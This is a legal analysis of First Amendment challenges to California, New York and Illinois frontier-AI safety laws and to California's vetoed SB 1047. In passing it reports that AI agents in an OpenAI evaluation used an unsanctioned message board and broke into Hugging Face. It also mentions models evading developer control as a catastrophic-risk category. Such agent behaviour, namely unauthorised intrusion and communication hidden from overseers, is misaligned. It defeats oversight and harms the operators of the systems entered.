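Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the Illinois dates and penalties, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's starting date.

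New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating frontier models in the state until they file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Neither law expressly lets officials refuse a complete filing, so although the requirement resembles a licence, officials have little of the discretion that the mayor had in *Lakewood*. But the statement must include whatever information the agency requires, so the filing could become more like a licence application if the agency kept adding questions.

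### The duties in order of legal exposure

From most to least likely to fail in court, the disclosure duties are:

1. Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, because they can require a forecast on a disputed subject, in a category that the state defined.
2. Published frameworks. These mostly describe a company's own procedures, but a company that has none must write one.
3. Illinois's published audits, which make a company post someone else's criticism of it. The auditor checks compliance and does not have to say how dangerous AI is.
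4. Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which may contain the same kind of forecast but go only to officials.
5. Incident reports, which mostly describe events and are also confidential.
6. Basic facts about a model. A list of supported languages is about as controversial as a list of ingredients.

The gap between the first and second duties is wider than the gaps between later ones. A court could also uphold only part of a duty, for example the requirement to publish a framework but not the requirement to justify changing it.

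### Existing policies and new ones

As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, *X Corp.* left states some room to make platforms disclose their existing moderation policies. That helps states against companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which published safety frameworks before any law required them to. It helps less against a company that has no framework and believes the danger is imaginary. After a year, that company would have an existing policy too, but only because the state had required it to write one.

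The states' best argument is that a duty to have safety procedures regulates conduct, even if the procedures must be written down. Federal workplace rules, for example, require employers who use hazardous chemicals to keep a written programme for warning their workers. A state could require a developer to protect its weights and publish a general description of how it does so. The argument is weaker for the part of the framework that defines when a capability "could pose a catastrophic risk", because that definition is a judgement about AI, not a procedure.

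California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a sceptical company could write that it considers a particular risk remote and tests for it only briefly. New York requires detail, which makes such an answer harder to give.

Readers will not mistake the Illinois audit report for the developer's opinion, because the lead auditor signs it and the developer can publish a rebuttal beside it. This weakens the comparison a developer might make to the Florida law that required newspapers to print candidates' replies. Public companies already file their auditors' opinions with their accounts. The part most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge is the auditor's recommendations for improvement, which the company must publish even if it disagrees with them.

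### Telling an agency instead of the public

A confidential report burdens a company less than a public one, because the company doesn't have to make statements to customers or critics at the state's prompting. Governments collect a lot of information confidentially, including forecasts. Federal law requires many chemical plants to analyse their worst possible accidental release and submit the analysis. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to those analyses, partly because it feared that terrorists would use them.

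Confidentiality does not fully protect a reporting requirement from a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to report on children's services even though the reports went only to the attorney general. A state would also have trouble defending a required summary of internal-use risk as commercial speech if the model is not for sale, because the summary has no obvious connection to a transaction. The state would do better to defend the summary as an ordinary part of supervising a hazardous activity.

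Challengers could also use the confidential channel to argue against the public duties. A developer could say that California has a less restrictive alternative, because it can learn about released models privately, just as it can learn about internal risks. The state could reply that hospitals also need the information to decide whether to rely on a model, and outside scientists need it to check for mistakes. Neither group can read a confidential file.

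Even incident reports involve some judgement. During the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board. To decide whether such an event is reportable as deception, a developer must judge whether the agents were deceiving it, whether the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour, and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that concluded in good faith that the risk had not materially increased could still face a penalty if the attorney general disagreed. A legislature could avoid most of this judgement by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside computer without permission, regardless of what the developer thinks it signifies.

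### Is a risk assessment like an emissions figure?

Suppose a developer must publish a summary of its assessment of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The two sides would disagree over whether the summary is more like the emissions figures the Ninth Circuit allowed in *Sanchez* or the climate-risk reports it blocked.

California would compare a developer's risk assessment to a company's emissions figures. It would argue that the developer tests its own product, using methods and thresholds it selected, and that the law does not require a particular conclusion. A finding that novices completed 40 per cent of a laboratory task with the model, against 25 per cent with a search engine, would be a measurement. Emissions figures also involve estimates and can make a company look just as bad. California could add that public companies must discuss the main risks to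 their business in their annual reports, so the law already permits some compelled forecasting.

The developer would compare its risk assessment to the climate-risk report. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from a test score, it has to guess how many people want to make a weapon, whether they could obtain the materials and whether its safeguards would stop them. Its own records contain little of this information. AI researchers disagree sharply about these dangers, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the cancer warning for glyphosate because reputable scientists disagreed. The state also defines the category of risk, so a company that regards a model "evading the control" of its developer as science fiction still has to assess and report on that possibility.

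The document's test methods and scores are like emissions figures, while its statement about whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is like a climate forecast. *X Corp.* protected platforms from having to reveal their opinions, so California can't defend requiring that statement just by saying that "we concluded that the risk is low" is a true fact about the company. California's best argument for distinguishing *X Corp.* is that those opinions concerned other people's posts, whereas a developer is assessing something it sells. Courts in the Ninth Circuit would probably uphold the duty to publish test results, but they are somewhat more likely than not to strike down the duty to publish conclusions about catastrophic risk.

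Federal courts in the other two states, New York and Illinois, would start from different precedents. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied *Zauderer* review and upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contained mercury, although the law was not meant to prevent deception. That ruling would help New York defend factual disclosures. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state law that required shops to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games deserved the sticker was a matter of opinion. A developer could argue that deciding which risks are catastrophic is also a matter of opinion.

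Under intermediate scrutiny, the states would also need evidence that publication makes anyone safer. They have no studies comparable to those on emissions reporting that helped California in *Sanchez*. California's legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, but it gave no measure of what better reports would achieve. By the time a case reached trial, California could compare reports from before and after 2026 and look for instances where outside experts caught a flawed test.

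### Holding companies to what they publish

All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clauses mention only large ones.

Suppose a framework promises a specific biology test before every release. If the company skips the test but announces that it ran it, the state can punish the lie, at least when customers are the audience, because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. If the company skips the test and stays silent, it has broken a promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then named him, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from his claim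 for damages. The Court stressed that the newspapers had set the terms of their own obligation. A developer also chooses what to promise, even if it objects that the state made it write the framework.

The third possibility is that the company runs the test, concludes that the risk is low, and is wrong. Punishing it for that alone would penalise an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion is not false merely because events disprove it, but it can be misleading if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A safety law could use the same rule and punish a company for saying "We believe the risk is low" if it didn't believe this, or if it concealed that its own testers had warned that the risk was high.

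The present exception protects less than that, because a sincere statement is punishable if a court later finds it unreasonable. The ban also covers more than advertisements and required reports, so it could apply to a chief executive who tells a newspaper that fears of catastrophe are nonsense. That remark would be part of a political debate, and the Supreme Court has protected even false statements about public officials unless the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about their truth. A legislature could fix the problem by limiting the ban to statements made to customers, investors or regulators, or by requiring knowledge or recklessness for statements made to anyone else.

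Vague promises are hard to enforce. If a company promises in its framework to release a model only when the benefits outweigh the risks, a court can check whether the company weighed them, but would be substituting its own opinion if it ruled that the company's judgment was wrong. Penalties for breaking promises also encourage vague wording, because a promise to "conduct appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break. And SB 53 appears to let a company weaken a promise shortly before a release and publish the change up to 30 days later.

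### Drafting choices and their cost

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements, to tie disclosures to products and how companies develop or use them, and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Each choice makes a law easier to defend in court, but readers learn less from the disclosures.

A law that requires developers to disclose only facts gives the public scores without the developer's view of what they mean, although the developer's staff may understand them better than anyone. A law tied closely to products may miss models that a company never sells, and the agents in the July break-in were taking part in an internal evaluation, not serving a customer. If each company uses its own categories, readers will find it hard to compare companies. Much of this difficulty already exists under SB 53, which lets developers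 set their own thresholds.

*AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a presentation by free-speech advocates to a Kentucky legislative committee, classes risk assessments, labels and watermarks as compelled speech. It warns that courts often reject disclosure requirements that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome, and recommends relying on existing fraud, defamation and discrimination law instead of special rules for AI. But fraud law mainly punishes deception, so it gives the public little help when a company discloses nothing.

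A stronger objection is that even a purely factual mandate can change what models output. xAI argued that California wanted to influence Grok by exposing its training data. Requiring developers to publish a model's score on dangerous biology questions could have a similar effect. A developer might train its model to refuse more questions to improve its score, and a student could then be denied a lawful answer to a harmless question.

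Most product disclosures have a similar effect. Restaurants that must post calorie counts, for example, may change their recipes. The constitutional danger depends on the subject the state picks. Pressure to do well on a weapons test does not favour any political view, whereas a required score for "misinformation" would push models towards the state's view of what is true. New York's law is more open to this abuse than California's because it lets officials consider additional publication requirements. A legislature could reduce the pressure on developers to make models refuse too much by also requiring them to publish how often their models refuse harmless scientific questions.

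The clause that most needs rewriting is the one in SB 53 that requires large developers to summarise their "assessments of catastrophic risks" and the results. A safer version might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish a record of each test it has run of the model's ability to help make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or to break into computers. The record shall state what the test measured, the date, the model version, the score, and any threshold the developer set in advance. The developer may explain what the results mean, but need not state whether the model poses a catastrophic risk.

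This replaces a forecast with entries from the developer's records. The public would no longer see the developer's overall conclusion unless the developer volunteered it, but the state could still ask for it in a confidential report. The public would also learn less from the new clause about loss of control, which is harder to score. Because a company that ran fewer tests would have less to publish, the legislature would need a separate duty to test, which it could defend as a regulation of conduct.

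### Challenges so far

No First Amendment challenge to any of the three laws was known by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and the companies with the most money to sue have shown little interest in doing so. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. The votes were 52–5 in the state senate and 110–0 in the house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But a company that already publishes a framework gives up little by endorsing a law that requires one, so its support is weak evidence of how much the law burdens companies that don't publish one.

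xAI is a more likely challenger, since it has already sued over AB 2013 and over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, but it relied on equal protection and not on free speech. Ben Rashkovich of LASST, the group that filed the brief supporting California against xAI, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws pausing and restarting unpredictably. All three safety laws have severability clauses, which ask a court to leave the rest of a law standing if it strikes down one part. A developer that defeated the published risk summaries would therefore probably still have to report incidents.

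## One bill taken through the whole analysis: California's SB 1047

A year before California settled for disclosure in SB 53, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have barred developers from releasing some models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature sent it to the governor at the end of August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29 and gave no First Amendment reason (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He objected that a rule based on a model's cost and computation could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, while applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

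No court ruled on the bill. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended its constitutionality in Lawfare that June, and Paradis argued in July that laws of this kind should face strict scrutiny. Neither essay analyzed the bill clause by clause, and both appeared before the legislature rewrote much of it in August, so applying their premises to the final text requires some inference.

### What the final text required

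The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation.

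The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it;
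- other grave harms of comparable severity.

A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The shutdown duty covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

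Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally except for training, evaluation or complying with the law. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It would have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

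The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

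### What changed after June

The version that the Lawfare essay describes let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain hazardous capabilities. The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead required "reasonable assurance." It kept the exemption, required certifications under penalty of perjury, and created a Frontier Model Division to review them. It also let courts order a developer to delete a model's weights if harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat.

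Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), says that the bill created no state licensing regime. That is true of the final text, under which auditors would have reported once a year and developers could have released models without waiting for a report. It is less clearly true of the committee's own version, which from 2028 would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before each release.

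The largest changes came in August. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and the express power to order deletion. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, this probably made the law less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

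The amendments also added a First Amendment problem. With the Division gone, the bill required developers to publish the protocols and audit reports they would previously have sent to it. This made the bill look less like a licence and more like a compelled-speech law. On August 16, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children.

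Some criticism of the bill therefore applies only to earlier drafts. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, warned that developers could go to prison for perjury, but the August changes removed that danger. The group also called the bill a prior restraint on code. The final text did not require any official to approve a model, so that objection can apply only to the release bar and to injunctions enforcing it.

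### If the weights express nothing

Under the Lawfare essay's premises, most of the bill raises no First Amendment question. Guarding weights, keeping a shutdown switch and running tests are conduct, and the weights themselves are not expressive. The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk needs more justification because it can keep a model's answers from the public. The essay treats a model as a tool for expression and applies intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass casualties is an important interest, and the ban leaves people free to use every other model.

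The essay accepts that this could be hard on developers. In its example, safety experts coax a model into designing a new bioweapon, and the developer has no reliable way to stop it. The developer would have to control what users can ask or shelve the model until safety research advances, and the essay finds no constitutional violation in either. It would object if California rejected developers' certifications without reading them or set standards the state knew nobody could meet.

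This defence is weakest where the bill targets instructions. The clause on cyberattacks applies whether a model attacks a power grid itself or gives a person "precise instructions" for doing so. Both would count as hazardous capabilities under the essay's view, but only the instructions depend on a person reading them. A court that rejected the essay's view of outputs could uphold the part of the clause covering the model's own attacks and apply strict scrutiny to the part covering instructions.

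The exclusion for public information would help the state show that the bill was well tailored, but an August amendment narrowed it. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, and says the developer should not be excused just because each paper was public. This makes sense for safety because finding and combining the papers may be the hard part. But the bill therefore also restricted conclusions drawn from published science, and courts would normally protect a scientist who drew them.

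The essay's premises do not help California defend the publication duties. Employees write the safety protocol and an auditor writes the audit report, so both documents are human speech under any theory. Courts would apply the tests for compelled disclosure.

### If the weights are speech

Paradis cites SB 1047 as an example of a law regulating how companies develop and distribute models. On his premises, a language model's weights are pure speech, and the bill's restriction on releasing models would have had to pass strict scrutiny. California could easily have shown a compelling interest, but it would have struggled to prove that the danger was real, because in 2024 it had forecasts of catastrophe but no example of one.

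California would not necessarily have lost every case. Salib thinks strict scrutiny would endanger the best safety laws, but accepts that a law might survive if it penalised only the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for the nerve agent VX. SB 1047 came fairly close to that because it required mass casualties or enormous damage, though the words "comparable severity" and "unreasonable risk" made it broader. If testers had shown that a particular model could guide a novice to a working weapon, California might have successfully defended the bar as applied to that model.

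These premises also change the analysis of the safety protocol, which had to set out how the developer would avoid *producing* a dangerous model. That might mean leaving some texts out of the training data, a choice Paradis regards as editorial. Securing the weights and being able to switch the model off do not affect what it represents, so those duties would face the *O'Brien* test at most. Paradis also argues that a law targeting a model's size would face strict scrutiny, but the threshold in SB 1047 only determines who has the other duties.

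Paradis would allow more regulation of outputs than many free-speech scholars would. He thinks existing doctrine would support laws that stop AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for contract killing. Instructions for a nerve agent seem no different, so a duty to block them would probably stand. But the constitutional test might depend on how the developer blocked them. A separate filter that withholds the answer is an algorithm and gets the milder test, while retraining the model to refuse changes the weights and triggers strict scrutiny. The user sees the same refusal either way, so the distinction between algorithms and weights seems a poor basis for choosing the test.

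The table applies both sets of premises to the final text.

| Provision | Object regulated | Lawfare essay: covered, test, likely result | Paradis: covered, test, likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights; ability to shut down | How the developer stores and runs the model | Not covered; no speech test; stands | Incidental burden at most; *O'Brien*; stands |
| Adopting and following a protocol | How the developer builds and tests the model | Not covered; no speech test; stands | Covered where it alters training; strict scrutiny there; that part doubtful |
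| Safeguards against dangerous answers | Outputs | Covered as a tool; intermediate scrutiny; stands | Covered as instructions; *O'Brien*; probably stands if a filter is enough |
| Bar on unsafe release | Weights and public access to the model | Weights not covered, public access covered; intermediate scrutiny; stands | Covered; strict scrutiny; probably falls without proof about the particular model |
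| Publishing the protocol and audit report | The developer's and auditor's own statements | Covered; disclosure tests; mostly stands | Same |
| Annual statement of compliance | A risk forecast for the attorney general | Covered; disclosure tests; doubtful | Same |
| Incident reports | An account of events for the attorney general | Covered; disclosure tests; stands | Same |

### Which disagreements change a result

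The two sets of premises lead to different results only for the release bar and the part of the protocol that affects training. Whether weights are instructions or data makes no difference to the shutdown duty, the audits or the incident reports. Replacing Paradis with Lyons, a stricter critic, would also put the safeguards in doubt, because Lyons holds that laws regulating a chatbot's message face strict scrutiny.

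The undisputed provisions could matter in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. SB 1047 exempted reasonable evaluation from its bar on use and release, but if the bill had been in force and had covered those models, the shutdown duty and the safety protocol would still have applied, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

The Lawfare essay has the better argument on the release bar when people download the weights to run them, or when the model can carry out attacks itself. Its case for intermediate scrutiny is weaker when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the only danger comes from what the model tells users. A court could have upheld the bar in the first two situations and demanded much stronger evidence before upholding it in the third. The bill's severability clause would have allowed this, because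 it preserved valid applications as well as valid provisions.

A challenger who wanted to strike down the whole prohibition would have had to meet *Moody*'s test for facial challenges. Paradis limits his argument to language models, but SB 1047 applied to any model above the thresholds, including one trained on protein structures. That broader scope would have helped California very little, since nearly every model that costs $100 million to train is a language model. The variety of dangers and forms of release that the prohibition covered would have helped more.

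### Three changes to the bill

#### A much lower threshold

Suppose the legislature had set the threshold at 10²³ operations and dropped the $100 million minimum. At the price implied by the bill's figures, training a model at that threshold would cost about $100,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

The release bar would fare about the same under either set of premises, because it would still stop only models that posed an unreasonable risk. A lower threshold would answer part of Newsom's objection and make it harder for challengers to object, as the Supreme Court did in *Brown*, that the state had singled out one source of the danger.

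The result is the opposite for the audit and publication duties. The largest penalty for a first violation would fall to $10,000, but the cost of hiring an auditor would not fall in proportion. Thousands of people who had built harmless models would have to write protocols and pay for annual reports. Many would have nothing to sell, so the state could not easily call the reports commercial speech. Courts would probably strike down these duties for non-commercial researchers even if they accepted everything in the Lawfare essay. The whole bill could also fail intermediate scrutiny if the state had no evidence that models of this size were dangerous.

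#### "Harmful persuasion" as a critical harm

If the legislature had added "large-scale persuasion that harms the public" to the list of critical harms, the bar on release would have applied to a model because it was good at changing people's minds.

On the premises of Paradis, the bar already faced strict scrutiny, and this version would almost certainly fail. California could not compare persuasion to instructions, because an argument has its effect by convincing someone. The clause would also be hard to defend on the reasoning of the Lawfare essay, which agrees that courts should strike down a law against AI criticism of the government. Whoever enforced a ban on harmful persuasion would have to decide which opinions harm the public. The result for this part of the bar changes from "stands" to "falls", and the two sides agree.

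A narrower clause on deception might survive if courts accepted Salib's premises. He argues that courts protect some false statements only so that speakers will not be afraid to make true ones, and that this reason does not apply to a machine with no rights. He would let legislators restrict false outputs if they policed factual accuracy and not "orthodoxy of opinion". But he neglects the effect on readers. A developer that feared penalties for false answers would make its model avoid disputed subjects, and people would lose true answers along with false ones. A ban on models that impersonate a bank to steal passwords would be much safer constitutionally, because ordinary fraud law already forbids this.

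#### A state licence

Finally, suppose developers needed a state licence to release a covered model. Legislators considered something close to this in the committee's plan for auditors' certificates.

On the Lawfare essay's premises, the bill would stand without a licence requirement, but with one, its validity would depend on the licensing procedure. Weights would still not be speech, but officials would control the public's access to a tool for expression, so the licence would need clear standards, a deadline for decisions and prompt access to a court.

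If the weights are pure speech, a licence requirement would probably not change the result, because the bill's bar on release would probably have failed anyway. But courts would strike down more of the law. Under the actual bill, the developer of a safe model could release it and so had little to challenge in the bar. A licence would make that developer wait too, so every application of the requirement would raise the same objection, and a facial challenge would be much easier to win.

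Using accredited private auditors would not solve the problem. If the state forbids release without an auditor's certificate, an auditor's refusal blocks release just as an official's would.

### Rulings that would change the analysis today

The Third Circuit's February 2026 decision on gun files makes it harder to show that weights are speech, because expressive training data would not be enough by itself. But the decision does not bind courts in California.

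*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) would help California defend the duty to secure weights, which is content-neutral. It would help less with the ban on release when the danger comes from a model's explanations. In those cases, California could cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but a court would have to extend that ruling beyond sexual material.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings on compelled disclosure would matter most. Under *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, California could probably still require a developer to publish its testing procedures. The annual statement of compliance would be more vulnerable to challenge because it had to include an assessment of the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might cause, which resembles the climate-risk forecasts that the court blocked California from requiring. SB 1047 exempted unredacted protocols and audit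 reports from public-records requests, but not these statements. A legislature reviving the bill should at least extend the exemption to them.

In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, which followed SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that its amendments would make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down but, unlike SB 1047, would not require them to be able to. The disclosure duty imposes less on developers, but under the rulings above it is no safer in court, because requiring a statement about an off switch compels speech, while a duty to keep a working one would survive whichever side's premises a court accepted.
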